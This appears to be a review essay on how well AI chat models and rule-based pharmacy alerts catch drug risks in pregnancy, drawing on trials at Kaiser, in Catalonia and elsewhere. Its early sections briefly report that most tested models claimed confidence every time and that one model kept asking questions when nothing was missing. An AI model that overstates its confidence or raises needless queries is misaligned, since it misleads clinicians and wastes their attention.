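Models can give good advice about medicines in pregnancy when someone asks for it. In *Large language models show high clinical safety but differences in completeness*, Vossen, Baraliakos and Polyzou (2026) put 54 questions about fertility, pregnancy and breastfeeding in women with rheumatic diseases to ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok in February 2026. The paper lists the first three as GPT-5.2, V-4 and 1.5 Pro, but these versions may be wrong because the prompt asked the models to state them. Ten rheumatologists scored the answers from 1 to 5, mainly by comparing them with European guidelines. Average safety scores ranged from 4.12 to 4.38. Completeness scores varied more, from 3.46 for Gemini to 4.24 for DeepSeek.

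The rheumatologists knew which model had written each answer, and their individual scores often disagreed. Even if the averages are accurate, they don't show that a model would consider pregnancy when the question doesn't mention it. The questions were about reproduction, so the models never had to work out that it was relevant. A doctor who asks which drug to give a 30-year-old woman with painful joints provides no such cue, and a model that can explain a drug's risks in pregnancy very well might still recommend that drug without asking whether she is pregnant.

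The researchers also began their questions with "Do you feel confident with", which let the models say where their knowledge was weak. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini always answered yes. Grok distinguished between high and moderate confidence, but the study did not establish whether its answers were better when it claimed high confidence.

A more relevant test would give the model ordinary prescribing requests for women whose pregnancy status is missing, and count how often it asks about pregnancy before recommending a drug that could be harmful to pregnant women. The test should also include male patients, and drugs for which pregnancy makes no difference, because otherwise a model that always asks would get a perfect score. Some of the notes should contain hints, such as a missed period, to help distinguish noticing a clue from asking routinely.

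### Building the checks into the software

Limiting a language model to named sources can make its task easier. The liver audit shows how much this can reduce unsupported reassurance, though the result depends on the search. *Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* proposes a separate checker that compares every safety answer with the drug's label before the user sees it. The checker could catch a contraindication that the model missed, but not a risk that the label omits.

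Access to sources doesn't always improve a model's answers. When Ong and colleagues gave five models hospital guidelines and drug monographs to search, four became more accurate, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 51% to 49%. The tool should also list what it searched and when. A doctor learns much more from "No human data in the FDA label or the pregnancy registry, checked October 1" than from "no evidence found", and someone can check the first statement.

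A fixed field for unknowns prevents a fluent answer from skipping missing information. Afrasyab tested such fields on a subset of the questions. Under the plain prompt, 46.7% of answers were unsafe by GPT-5.4-nano's strict standard. Adding headings for present and missing evidence, without telling the model when to abstain, reduced this to 37.7%. The full prompt, which also told the model to avoid definite answers when information was insufficient, reduced it to 22.9%. But when the prompt kept the headings and told the model to commit to an answer, the rate rose to 79.8%. The field therefore helps only if the software lets the model withhold a definite answer when it lists missing evidence.

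The model shouldn't be the only source of entries in that field, because it often fails to identify what is missing. Ordinary software can check whether pregnancy status, kidney function and current medicines are recorded, and print "not recorded" for any that aren't. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) describes a more flexible check that runs before the language model answers. The check uses a map of medical knowledge to find the possible explanations for a question, identifies which missing fact would distinguish between them, and tries to obtain it. The paper reports support for this approach in controlled tests on two health tasks, but not yet with real users. The check can identify pregnancy status as a missing fact only if the map links the drug to pregnancy.

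In the woman's example, the language model could supplement the required pregnancy question by reading the notes for hints and adding a question the designers had not thought of. If the doctor entered "not known", the screen might read: "Pregnancy status: not known. Human pregnancy data for this drug: none in the current label. No recommendation until pregnancy status is confirmed." The designers should record how often each question changes a prescription. Doctors would soon learn to click past the questions if the model kept asking them when nothing was missing, as Qwen did in half of the complete cases.

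## Do pregnancy warnings change what is prescribed?

The best evidence comes from a randomized trial of a rule-based alert at Kaiser Permanente Colorado, a health plan with its own doctors and pharmacies and more than 400,000 members around Denver. Raebel, Carroll and colleagues (2007), in *Randomized Trial to Improve Prescribing Safety During Pregnancy*, linked pharmacy, diagnosis and laboratory data to identify pregnant members. They randomly assigned about 11,100 women to usual care or to a group for whom an alert appeared if a doctor prescribed a drug in FDA category D or X, the two categories for drugs with evidence of fetal risk.

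The alert went to the pharmacist, not the doctor. Magid and Raebel, in *Improving Drug Safety*, the project's final report, describe how the plan's pharmacy alerts worked:

1. The software compared each new prescription with the patient's data. If it found a possible error, it did not print the label, so the pharmacist could not dispense the drug.
2. The pharmacist checked whether the alert was correct.
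3. If it was, the pharmacist called the prescriber and they agreed on what to do.
4. The pharmacist used a prepared script to explain any change to the patient, recorded the decision and released the label if the drug was still appropriate.

This design was more forceful than a purely advisory one. The doctor could not dismiss the alert with a click, because a second professional had to deal with it before the patient received the drug. For the doctor, it was close to a hard stop, although people still made the final decision.

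*The evidence for the effectiveness of safety alerts* (Ojeleye, Avery and colleagues, 2013), a systematic review of pharmacy alerts, reports that 177 women (2.9%) in the alert group received at least one category D or X drug, compared with 276 (5.5%) in usual care. That is 26 fewer women per 1,000, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* < 0.001). The usual-care figure is not unusually high. In *Prescription drug use in pregnancy*, the study of eight US health plans described earlier, 3.4% of women received a category D drug and 1.1% a category X drug after their first prenatal visit.

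The percentages imply about 6,100 women in the alert group and 5,000 in usual care. Random assignment with equal odds would almost never produce a gap that large, so either the assignment was uneven by design or women entered the two groups differently. This could affect the size of the benefit. If the extra 1,100 women in the alert group had no chance of receiving one of these drugs, the true reduction would be 36% instead of 47%, which is still substantial.

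### Why Kaiser stopped a trial that was working

Kaiser ended the trial early, mainly because of false alerts. The pharmacy system wrongly listed some drugs as contraindicated in pregnancy, and it identified some women as pregnant when they were not, because their diagnoses were updated late. A woman who had recently miscarried could still be listed as pregnant, and the pharmacist would then delay her prescription and might ask her about the pregnancy.

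Magid and Raebel also mention "low numbers of actual errors", although 276 women in usual care received a category D or X drug. Both can be true because a category D drug can be the right treatment, for example if a woman has severe epilepsy and safer drugs have failed. A pharmacist who called her doctor would find no error to correct. The trial's main result therefore counts prescriptions that warranted review, and doesn't show how many were mistakes.

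The same project tested alerts for patients aged 65 and over. The share of patients who received a potentially unsuitable drug fell from 2.2% to 1.8%, a much smaller effect than in the pregnancy trial, but Kaiser kept the alerts in routine use. Age is a better trigger than pregnancy because the software has every patient's date of birth, whereas a recorded pregnancy may already have ended.

Trials stopped early because the results look good tend to exaggerate the benefit. Kaiser stopped this trial for a different reason, so that concern is weaker here. Ojeleye and colleagues rated the randomization as having a low risk of bias but could not tell whether the false alerts had biased the results.

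Nobody knows whether the alerts prevented any birth defects, and a trial large enough to find out would be very difficult to run. Suppose that 3% of babies have a birth defect even with the alerts, and that one in ten of the exposures prevented by the alerts would have caused another one, which is deliberately high for most drugs. The alerts would then lower the rate by 0.26 percentage points, from 3.26% to 3%. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* at the usual 5% significance level, the number of women needed in each group is roughly

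$$n \approx \frac{16\,p\,(1-p)}{d^2}$$

where *p* is the average rate in the two groups. With *p* = 0.031 and *d* = 0.0026, each group would need about 71,000 women, more than ten times as many as Kaiser had. Researchers therefore measure prescriptions instead, and Magid and Raebel say they are confident that fewer medication errors mean less harm. That is a reasonable inference for an overdose in a patient with kidney disease. It is less secure in pregnancy, where stopping a drug can also do harm.

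### Alerts for women who might become pregnant

A drug can harm a fetus before anyone knows about the pregnancy, so an alert that relies on a recorded pregnancy comes too late for many women. Schwarz (2012) reports a trial in western Pennsylvania that tested alerts about women who might become pregnant. The trial ran from October 2008 to April 2010 at an academic clinic and a community practice, and randomly assigned 41 primary care clinicians to one of two alert designs. The simple alert warned that the drug could cause birth defects. The elaborate one added information tailored to the patient and links to a prepared set of orders.

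The researchers wanted clinicians to talk to more patients about birth defects and contraception. They did not aim to reduce the use of these drugs, because in most cases there was no equally effective alternative without the risk. In the trial's registration, University of Pittsburgh's *Electronic Notification of Teratogenic Risks (PREVENT)*, they had also predicted fewer prescriptions for drugs that can cause birth defects, so the goals in the paper are narrower than the original ones.

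The elaborate alert did not produce a significantly larger improvement than the simple one (*p* = 0.87). The trial had only 41 clinicians and could have missed a modest difference, but its result gives designers no reason to expect much from extra detail alone. Every clinician received one of the two alerts, so the randomized comparison can't show whether either was better than no alert.

In 13% of cases with an alert, clinicians replaced the drug with another that might also cause birth defects. A doctor might, for example, swap an ACE inhibitor for an angiotensin receptor blocker, another type of blood pressure drug that can harm a fetus. Some of these changes may have reduced the risk, but a hospital that only checks whether doctors cancelled the original order would count every change as a success. The software should also check the replacement, and preferably suggest a safer drug in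 the first alert.

In another trial, *Promoting Safe Prescribing in Primary Care With a Contraceptive Vital Sign* (2012), 26 internists saw each woman's pregnancy intentions and contraceptive use immediately before her visit, while 27 others received only the standard information. The study covered 5,371 visits by 2,304 women. Documentation of contraception increased from a baseline of 23%. Better records would make an alert more accurate, but part of this increase may reflect the information the researchers had collected for the doctors, and documenting contraception does not in itself change what is prescribed.

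Alerts to doctors can work when the message is specific. *Impact of implementing alerts about medication black-box warnings in electronic health records* (Yu, Seger and Lasser, 2011) studied outpatient reminders based on black-box warnings, the most serious kind on a US drug label. According to AHRQ's summary, the alerts about drugs contraindicated in pregnancy were effective, although overall prescribing of contraindicated drugs did not fall. A hospital that looked only at the overall figure could have switched off a useful pregnancy alert.

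### Why doctors in Catalonia ignored most pregnancy alerts

Catalonia's public health service introduced a less forceful system, PREFASEG, in 2008. When a primary care doctor starts a new treatment, the software checks it against the patient's record. If it finds a problem, it shows the risk and any alternatives, but the doctor can still continue with the prescription.

Pons-Mesquida, Oms-Arias and colleagues (2021), in *Safer prescription of drugs*, analyzed the PREFASEG alerts that 6,411 doctors received from 2016 to 2018. The doctors ignored 22,324 (66%) of the 34,063 alerts about drugs that can harm a fetus. That share was slightly lower than the 72% for all types of alert, but it rose from 64% in 2016 to 67% in 2018.

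The average doctor received fewer than two pregnancy alerts a year, out of about 228 alerts of all kinds. If alert fatigue explains some of the ignored pregnancy warnings, it comes mostly from the other alerts, so improving the pregnancy rules would do little to reduce it.

Doctors were probably right to ignore some of the pregnancy alerts. A drug may be dangerous only at a particular stage of pregnancy, and PREFASEG could not take the trimester into account. Ibuprofen caused 10,864 of the alerts and aspirin 4,336, together 45% of the total. The best-established risks of ibuprofen are in later pregnancy, and doctors prescribe low-dose aspirin to some pregnant women to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous blood pressure disorder. An alert that doesn't account for dose and timing will warn against that treatment too.

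Some records were also out of date. Pons-Mesquida and colleagues say that PREFASEG may have warned doctors about women who were no longer pregnant but whose status nobody had corrected. Much the same problem helped end the Kaiser trial a decade earlier. Recording the due date would help, because the software could calculate the stage of pregnancy and clear the entry after the expected birth. Someone would still have to update the record if the pregnancy ended early.

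The data don't show how many of the 22,324 decisions were wrong, because the researchers analyzed totals rather than individual patients. If doctors ignored every ibuprofen and aspirin alert, they ignored only 38% of the alerts for other, more dangerous drugs. If the only alerts they accepted were for ibuprofen and aspirin, they ignored all the alerts for the other drugs. The actual share is presumably somewhere in between.

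The 34% acceptance rate is hard to interpret too. PREFASEG counted an alert as accepted if the doctor did not prescribe the drug that triggered it. A doctor who switched to another harmful drug, as in Pennsylvania, would therefore count as accepting the alert, while one who kept the drug but monitored the patient as advised would count as ignoring it. The study also had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether some doctors would have changed their minds without a warning.

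Pons-Mesquida and colleagues suggest considering a block on prescriptions with severe problems. That might be justified for the acne drug isotretinoin. But a block that relied on the existing pregnancy entries would also stop women who were no longer pregnant from getting treatment.

### Pregnancies missing from the record

Doctors can at least see the false alert caused by an incorrect pregnancy entry, whereas a missing entry causes no alert. In *GPs' awareness of pregnancy*, Houben, Swart and colleagues (2023) measured how often entries might be missing in the Netherlands by linking a national birth registry with family doctors' records. They examined 140,976 pregnancies between 2004 and 2020 that had lasted at least 16 weeks.

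| What the family doctor's record contained | Share of all pregnancies | In 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Any sign of pregnancy, including free-text notes | 70% | 77% |
| A coded diagnosis of pregnancy | 48% | 63% |
| Pregnancy entered as a contraindication | 13% | 22% |

The last row matters most for decision support because the software warned about unsuitable drugs only if someone had entered pregnancy in a separate list of contraindications. A coded diagnosis of pregnancy elsewhere in the record did not trigger a warning. In 2020, the alerts could therefore work for at most 22% of pregnancies, although 63% had a coded diagnosis. Automatically copying the diagnosis to the contraindication list would fix much of this without a new algorithm.

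In the Netherlands, midwives usually provide pregnancy care. Under guidelines, they should inform the family doctor, but the midwives' and doctors' computer systems are not automatically linked. Family doctors also issue many repeat prescriptions without seeing the patient, so they may have no occasion to ask whether she is pregnant. Pregnancy information can also get lost within a hospital. AHRQ PSNet's *Sick and Pregnant* discusses a case in which staff lost track of a patient's pregnancy when they handed over her care.

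In 3% of the Dutch pregnancies, the family doctor prescribed a drug that can cause birth defects and that pregnant women should avoid, at least temporarily. At the first such prescription, only 13% of these women had a coded pregnancy and only 26% had any sign of pregnancy in their records. Women whose pregnancies the doctor never coded had higher odds of receiving one of these drugs than women whose pregnancies were coded (odds ratio 1.59, 95% confidence interval 1.49 to 1.70). Doctors prescribed one of the drugs, isotretinoin, about 30 times as often when there was no coded pregnancy, although the absolute numbers were small.

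This doesn't prove that better records would prevent all these prescriptions. Some women received the drug before they knew they were pregnant, so nobody could have recorded the pregnancy. A doctor may also know about a pregnancy without coding it, and women who see their doctor regularly may differ in other ways from those who don't. Houben and colleagues adjusted for age, the computer system and several other characteristics, but couldn't rule out every such difference.

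They also found that, of 1,160 women who had received one of these drugs before their doctor coded the pregnancy, only 127 (11%) received one again afterward. This fits the idea that doctors stop prescribing such drugs once they know about the pregnancy. However, the most common drug was doxycycline, an antibiotic that patients often take for a short course, so many of the prescriptions would have ended anyway.

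### Which women should trigger an alert?

Designers can avoid the problem of missing pregnancy entries by showing the alert for every woman of reproductive age. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2011) tested whether a set of rules could find pregnant patients prescribed drugs known to cause birth defects. In *Detecting pregnancy use of non-hormonal category X medications in electronic medical records*, they discuss the trade-off between showing an alert for all women of reproductive age and showing it only for recorded pregnancies.

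Suppose doctors are about to prescribe such a drug to 10,000 women of reproductive age, 300 of whom (3%) are pregnant. In the basic version of the narrower alert, the record correctly shows 60% of the pregnancies and wrongly shows 0.5% of the other 9,700 women as pregnant. These numbers are invented, although 60% is close to the share of Dutch pregnancies with a coded diagnosis in 2020.

| Who triggers the alert | Alerts | Pregnant women flagged | Pregnant women missed | Share of alerts that are correct |
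|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every woman of reproductive age | 10,000 | 300 | 0 | 3% |
| Recorded pregnancies | 229 | 180 | 120 | 79% |
| Recorded pregnancies, if 2% of other women have an incorrect entry | 374 | 180 | 120 | 48% |
| Recorded pregnancies, if the record shows only 13% of them | 88 | 39 | 261 | 45% |

The narrow alert is correct about 79% of the time but misses 40% of pregnancies. The broad alert misses none, but 97 of every 100 alerts concern a woman who isn't pregnant. In the third row, out-of-date entries wrongly mark only 2% of the 9,700 women who aren't pregnant, but this makes more than half of the narrow alerts wrong.

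The number of women each alert protects depends on how often doctors respond correctly. If they respond correctly to 80% of the narrow alerts for pregnant women, 144 women benefit. To match this with the broad alert, doctors would have to respond correctly for 48% of the pregnant women while also handling 9,700 alerts for other patients. If they got used to dismissing the broad alert and responded correctly for only 10% of the pregnant women, 30 would benefit.

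The broad alert can also prompt a helpful conversation about contraception with a woman who isn't pregnant but may conceive while taking the drug, and this calculation leaves out that benefit. If that conversation is the alert's purpose, as it was in Pennsylvania, it makes little sense to count her alert as false. Discussing contraception once, at the start of treatment, would be better than repeating the warning at every renewal.

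A combined design may work better than either alert. The software could show a firm warning for recorded pregnancies and a question about pregnancy for everyone else. If 90% of the 120 women with unrecorded pregnancies and 1% of the women who aren't pregnant answered yes, as in the earlier example of a required question, the tool would find another 108 pregnancies and raise about 97 false flags. In total, it would find 288 of the 300 pregnancies, and 67% of its warnings would be correct. This would require nearly 9,800 questions. The 90% is optimistic because many unrecorded pregnancies are early.

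The woman in the running example is eight weeks pregnant, but her record doesn't show it, so the narrow alert does nothing. The broad alert and the question both give her doctor a chance to find out.

### Warnings about drugs with no data

All these alerts concerned drugs with known or suspected risks. None of the studies tested a warning that a drug lacks adequate human pregnancy data. *The critical need for clinical decision support systems* (2019), a review of tools for managing medicines in women who could become pregnant, also focused on drugs that may cause birth defects.

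The Kaiser result is therefore only indirect evidence for a "no data" flag. A pharmacist who calls about isotretinoin can give the doctor a clear reason to stop, but one who calls about an untested drug can only point out the uncertainty, and the doctor may reasonably continue. The flag would also appear much more often, since far more women in the eight US health plans received category C drugs than D or X drugs. Kaiser found the rate of false alerts unacceptable even though its system covered only D and X.

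A trial of "no data" warnings would need a different measure of success. For isotretinoin, fewer prescriptions to pregnant women is a good result. For an untested drug, the same fall could mean that women were going without treatment they needed. Researchers could count how often doctors check for pregnancy, how often they switch to a better-studied drug that works equally well, and how often the patient's illness gets worse. They should also compare clinics that show both kinds of warning with clinics that show only known risks, because doctors who often see "no data" messages might start to dismiss the isotretinoin warning too.

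## When do clinicians act on alerts, and when do they override them?

Nobody has tested warnings that a drug lacks pregnancy data, but Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020), in *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, pooled 122 trials of other rule-based CDS, covering 1.2 million patients and 10,790 clinicians. CDS raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6). In the typical comparison group, 39.4% of patients received that care, so CDS would raise the figure to about 45%. For prescribing, the improvement was 4.4 points.

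The effect on patients' health was much smaller. Thirty of the trials measured results such as whether patients reached a target blood pressure, and the median improvement was 0.3 percentage points. One would expect a small effect even from useful advice. If a treatment prevents one heart attack for every 50 people who take it, giving it to an extra 5.8% of patients prevents about one heart attack per 900 patients, which most trials are too small to detect. In an editorial published with the meta-analysis, Sarkar still calls these systems' performance disappointing.

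Results also varied widely between trials. In a quarter of them, care improved by 10 to 62 points. Improvements were larger in children's care and where few patients were already receiving the recommended care, but these two factors explained almost none of the variation. A hospital therefore can't assume that its alert will improve care by close to 5.8 points.

A newer meta-analysis, *Clinical decision support systems for maternity care*, found that CDS increased the odds of the desired result by 69% (odds ratio 1.69, 95% confidence interval 1.24 to 2.30). When Kwan and colleagues calculated their result the same way, the odds ratio was 1.43 (1.30 to 1.58). The intervals overlap and the maternity review included paper-based tools, so the comparison doesn't show that CDS works better in maternity care.

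Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, reached a more favorable conclusion. They reviewed 69 studies of alerts that appear at the moment of prescribing, and 58 of these (84%) reported better prescribing. This tally doesn't account for the size of the effect, so an improvement of 1 point counts as much as one of 40. Studies with weaker designs also reported a benefit more often. Of the 56 studies that compared prescribing before and after an alert or tracked it over time, 89% did so, compared with 8 of the 13 randomized trials (62%).

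Most of the studies did not meet the review's quality criteria. Only 12 of the 56 nonrandomized studies accounted for seasonal changes, and 29 clearly compared similar groups. Only 2 of the 13 randomized trials clearly hid upcoming group assignments from the people enrolling participants. Only 11 studies measured patient outcomes (the abstract says 10), and 7 of them reported a benefit.

In eight comparisons, Bell and colleagues could isolate the effect of drug-condition alerts, which would normally include pregnancy warnings. Prescribing improved in four, but neither of the two randomized trials among the eight found a benefit.

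### What an override rate leaves out

In earlier studies cited by Bell and colleagues, clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that clinicians at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of the software's 4.4 million alerts. Inpatient doctors there received 323 alerts for every 100 drugs they ordered.

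A clinician who judged every alert correctly would still override all the false ones, so these override rates don't show how often clinicians were wrong. The ideal override rate is one minus the positive predictive value, or 84% for the hypothetical pregnancy tool described earlier. A clinic that overrode a smaller share of that tool's alerts would be accepting some false ones.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) examined overrides of drug interaction alerts in 36 primary care practices in Boston, where clinicians had overridden 60% of 24,849 alerts. The researchers sampled 496 overrides from the 62 clinicians who overrode most often and judged 68% of them appropriate. The remaining overrides exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure or a dangerous excess of serotonin.

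The result was very different for drugs that can be unsafe for patients with poor kidney function. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, clinicians overrode 78% of the alerts, and reviewers judged only 29% of a sample of 289 overrides appropriate. If both samples were typical, clinicians wrongly overrode about 19% of all the interaction alerts and 55% of all the kidney alerts. This gap is much larger than the one between the override rates, which were 60% and 78%. The 19% may be too high, because Slight and colleagues deliberately chose the clinicians who overrode alerts most often.

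An override can also be reasonable when the clinician makes it and become unsafe later. The Boston software asked clinicians why they were overriding an alert, and the most common reason was that they would monitor the patient as recommended. For 121 appropriate overrides with this reason, charts showed that only 43 patients (36%) received the monitoring. The software already let clinicians order tests from the alert, so a later reminder about tests that nobody had ordered might be more useful.

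These reviews covered only overrides. Clinicians can also be wrong to accept an alert, for example by stopping a drug that the patient needs, and an acceptance rate counts that as a success.

### Severity grades and alerts on request

Alert systems can reduce needless interruptions by interrupting clinicians only for serious problems. *Improving acceptance of computerized prescribing alerts in ambulatory care* (2006) describes a system used in 31 Boston-area practices, whose designers chose a limited set of alerts and made only the most severe ones interruptive. Over six months, the system generated 18,115 alerts, 71% of which appeared without interrupting clinicians. Clinicians accepted 67% of the 5,182 interruptive alerts.

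This acceptance rate is high, but the study describes no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of grading from the effect of choosing better alerts. It also doesn't show how many accepted alerts prevented harm.

*Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites a comparison of two hospitals that seems to support grading alerts by severity more strongly. Clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital that graded them and 34% at the one that did not. But a 100% acceptance rate is suspiciously high. In the Boston practices that Slight and colleagues studied, clinicians who received a top-level alert had to stop one of the two drugs before they could continue. If the hospital with graded alerts had a similar rule, clinicians there accepted every top-level alert because the system blocked the order, not because they paid more attention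 to the warning.

Another way is to let doctors ask for advice. In *A Randomized Trial of the Effectiveness of On-demand versus Computer-triggered Drug Decision*, Tamblyn, Huang and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned 28 primary care doctors in Montreal to get alerts either on request or automatically. The software checked for problems such as excessive doses, interactions and duplicate drugs. Doctors in both groups could choose how severe a problem had to be before the software showed it.

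| | Alerts on request | Automatic alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribing problems that the software identified | 4,445 | 6,505 |
| Problems that doctors saw | 41 (0.9%) | 668 (10.3%) |
| Prescriptions that doctors revised after seeing the problem | 31 (76%) | 81 (12%) |
| Revisions as a share of all problems | 0.7% | 1.2% |

The acceptance rate was six times as high for alerts that doctors requested as for automatic alerts, but doctors hardly ever requested one. Automatic alerts therefore led to more revisions, even though doctors ignored 88% of them. Neither design did much, and the overall share of patients with a prescribing problem was about the same in both groups at the end of the trial. The trial had no group without alerts, so it can't show whether either design was better than having no alerts.

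Doctors who have to request advice must first suspect a problem, so this design is a poor safeguard against things they haven't considered, such as the pregnancy in the running example. The automatic group also missed most problems. About two-thirds of these misses occurred because the severity setting hid the problem, and another fifth because the doctor had not used the software.

Severity grades did not help doctors in the automatic group pick out the most dangerous problems. They revised 12.3% of the prescriptions that the software classed as absolutely contraindicated, 12.6% of those to avoid if possible and 10.3% of those that only called for caution. Some of the grades were based on incorrect data. The most common false alert in the top category, for an excessive dose of the osteoporosis drug alendronate, arose because pharmacists had recorded the length of treatment incorrectly.

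### Required answers and blocked orders

Designers can require clinicians to respond to a warning they might overlook as a passive notice. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues tested this approach in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (2010). The warnings concerned hospital patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner, with an anti-inflammatory painkiller, a combination that can cause serious bleeding. The researchers assigned 1,963 clinicians to receive either an alert that required a response or the commercial system's passive notice. The desired response was for the clinician to refrain from reordering the drug that had triggered the warning.

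Clinicians gave the desired response to 25% of the alerts that required an answer and 28% of the passive notices. After adjustment, the odds of inappropriate ordering were 22% higher when an answer was required, but the confidence interval was wide enough that a moderate effect in either direction is possible (odds ratio 1.22, 95% confidence interval 0.69 to 2.16). The trial provides no evidence that an extra click makes clinicians reconsider.

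An analysis by Kwan and colleagues seems to contradict this. It found that systems that made clinicians document a reason for declining the advice improved care by 4.8 points more than other systems. However, the confidence interval ran from 0.1 to 9.6 points, and the figure comes from comparing separate trials that differed in many other ways. The analysis also excluded trials that compared one CDS design directly with another, as the warfarin trial did. That trial is better evidence for the specific effect of requiring an answer, although it concerns only one combination of drugs.

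A much more forceful alert did change prescribing. Another trial in Philadelphia tested a nearly hard stop on orders combining warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause bleeding. Clinicians could usually get the order through only by calling the pharmacy. Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, reports that after 57.2% of these alerts, clinicians did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes, compared with 13.5% in the control group.

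The university's review board ended the trial after six months because four patients had waited for treatment they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. Penn Medicine says none of them came to harm, though Bell and colleagues describe the delays as clinically important.

The intervention group received 194 alerts, so a difference of 43.7 points means the near-hard stop prevented about 85 more reorders than the standard system would have. That is roughly one known delay for every 21 orders stopped. If delays and bleeds were equally serious, the design would do more good than harm only if more than 1 in 21 of the stopped orders would otherwise have led to a bleed. The trial did not establish that share, or how many clinicians reordered the drug after the 10 minutes were up.

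Brian Strom, who led the research, said in HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm than Good* that hospitals should use hard alerts very sparingly, and gave isotretinoin prescribed to a pregnant woman as a suitable case. The example fits because the drug can cause severe birth defects and a short delay in treating acne does little harm. A patient with a serious infection, however, may not be able to wait while a doctor calls the pharmacy. Whether a hard alert is justified therefore depends on both the harm the drug could cause and the harm of wrongly blocking the order.

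### Alerts that rest on incomplete data

Even a carefully designed alert can fire because the software can't read part of the record. From August 2022 to April 2023, Michigan Medicine ran a pilot trial of alerts for apixaban and rivaroxaban, two newer blood thinners with complicated dosing rules. The software compared each prescription with the drug label, using the patient's kidney function and other medicines (Smith, Lanham and colleagues, 2024, *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing*). When a clinician first entered a prescription that broke the rules, the software randomly assigned one of two versions of the alert, one of which also offered a referral to a pharmacist.

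The alerts appeared in 243 encounters with 134 clinicians, who changed the prescription in 83 of those encounters (34%). A manual review found that 16 alerts (6.6%) were false because of incomplete data. A typical cause was a dose typed as free text, such as an instruction to take half a tablet twice a day. The software read the tablet strength but not the instruction, so it calculated the wrong dose.

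False alerts of this kind explain at most 16 of the 160 prescriptions that clinicians left unchanged. The other 144 or more could include both deliberate exceptions and mistakes, which the pilot did not separate. The pilot also doesn't show how many of the 83 changes the alerts caused, because every clinician in the trial saw an alert. Unreadable doses could also have prevented alerts about real errors, and a review of alerts would miss those errors.

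False alerts may make clinicians less likely to act on correct ones. At community health centers in Oregon, software prompted clinicians to prescribe heart-protecting drugs to people with diabetes. The software could not read the part of the record that held some outside prescriptions, so it gave false alerts. *Cardiovascular care guideline implementation in community health centers in Oregon* concludes that this probably made clinicians trust the alerts less. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, a 2022 review by Kouri, Yamada and colleagues, *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, similarly found that uptake of CDS was higher where developers had formally checked the availability and quality of the patient data. The blog gives the review's average uptake as 34%, but only 12.4% of otherwise eligible studies reported uptake, so the average may not be typical.

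### How alert fatigue could work

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two meanings of alert fatigue. In cognitive overload, clinicians have too much to do and too many messages to sort, so they don't work out which ones matter. In desensitization, they stop responding to a particular alert because they have seen it so often. Fewer alerts overall should help with overload, while desensitization calls for fewer repeats of the same alert, such as a warning that returns at every renewal of a drug the patient has taken safely for years.

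In the study of kidney alerts, clinicians who had triggered more than 20 alerts overrode 90.5% of them, while those with 20 or fewer overrode 70% on average. Frequent overriding could cause the larger number of alerts, because a clinician who overrides a warning and keeps prescribing the drug may get the same warning at the next renewal. Clinicians with many patients whose prescriptions trigger these alerts may also know more about adjusting the drugs, and so override more often.

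Research on bedside monitoring has found similar behavior. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of monitor alerts, and 30 reported mainly negative effects. Some linked frequent false alarms to slower or weaker responses, and in some hospitals nurses turned alarms off or avoided them. This evidence applies only indirectly to prescribing alerts because, unlike alarms, they usually appear only when the doctor is already entering an order.

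Interviews suggest that the timing of alerts matters as well as their number. A clinician in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a chart for a specific purpose and being asked to update the patient's resuscitation status, which was not a priority then. Some clinicians in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* wanted non-urgent alerts in batches. That could work for a reminder about an overdue vaccination, but not for a warning about a drug the patient is about to take home.

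This evidence doesn't prove that adding one alert makes clinicians ignore others. If most alerts are wrong or irrelevant, dismissing them quickly may be sensible, even for a clinician who isn't tired of them. The doctors in the Montreal trial most often said that the problem was unimportant, that the benefit outweighed the risk or that they already knew about it. In the meta-analysis by Kwan and colleagues, the 17 trials whose designers had considered alert fatigue showed an improvement only 1.7 points larger than the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A better test would randomly assign clinicians to receive more or fewer low-value alerts, then compare how they respond to the same important ones. *A Late Attempt to Involve End Users* notes that there is little evidence on how many irrelevant alerts prescribers can tolerate.

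### When is one more alert worth showing?

An extra alert does more good than harm if

$$p\,h > c + a$$

where *p* is the chance that the alert is right, *h* is the average harm it averts when it is right, *c* is the cost of the interruption and *a* is the value of the attention it takes from later alerts. The value of *h* has to allow for clinicians who ignore the alert and for patients who would have been fine anyway.

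As an example with invented numbers, suppose one interruption counts as 1 unit of harm and one serious harm to a patient counts as 1,000. Suppose also that an interaction alert is correct 20% of the time, clinicians change the order because of 30% of the correct alerts, and 5% of those patients would otherwise have suffered serious harm. Then *h* is 0.3 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 15, and the average alert prevents 0.2 × 15 = 3 units of harm. If the clinician will see another 100 such alerts, they will prevent 300 units together. If one extra alert makes each of them 0.5% less effective, *a* is 1.5. Adding 1 unit for the interruption brings the harm from the extra alert to 2.5 units, so the alert is just worth showing. If it made the later alerts 1% less effective, the total would be 4 units and the hospital should leave it out.

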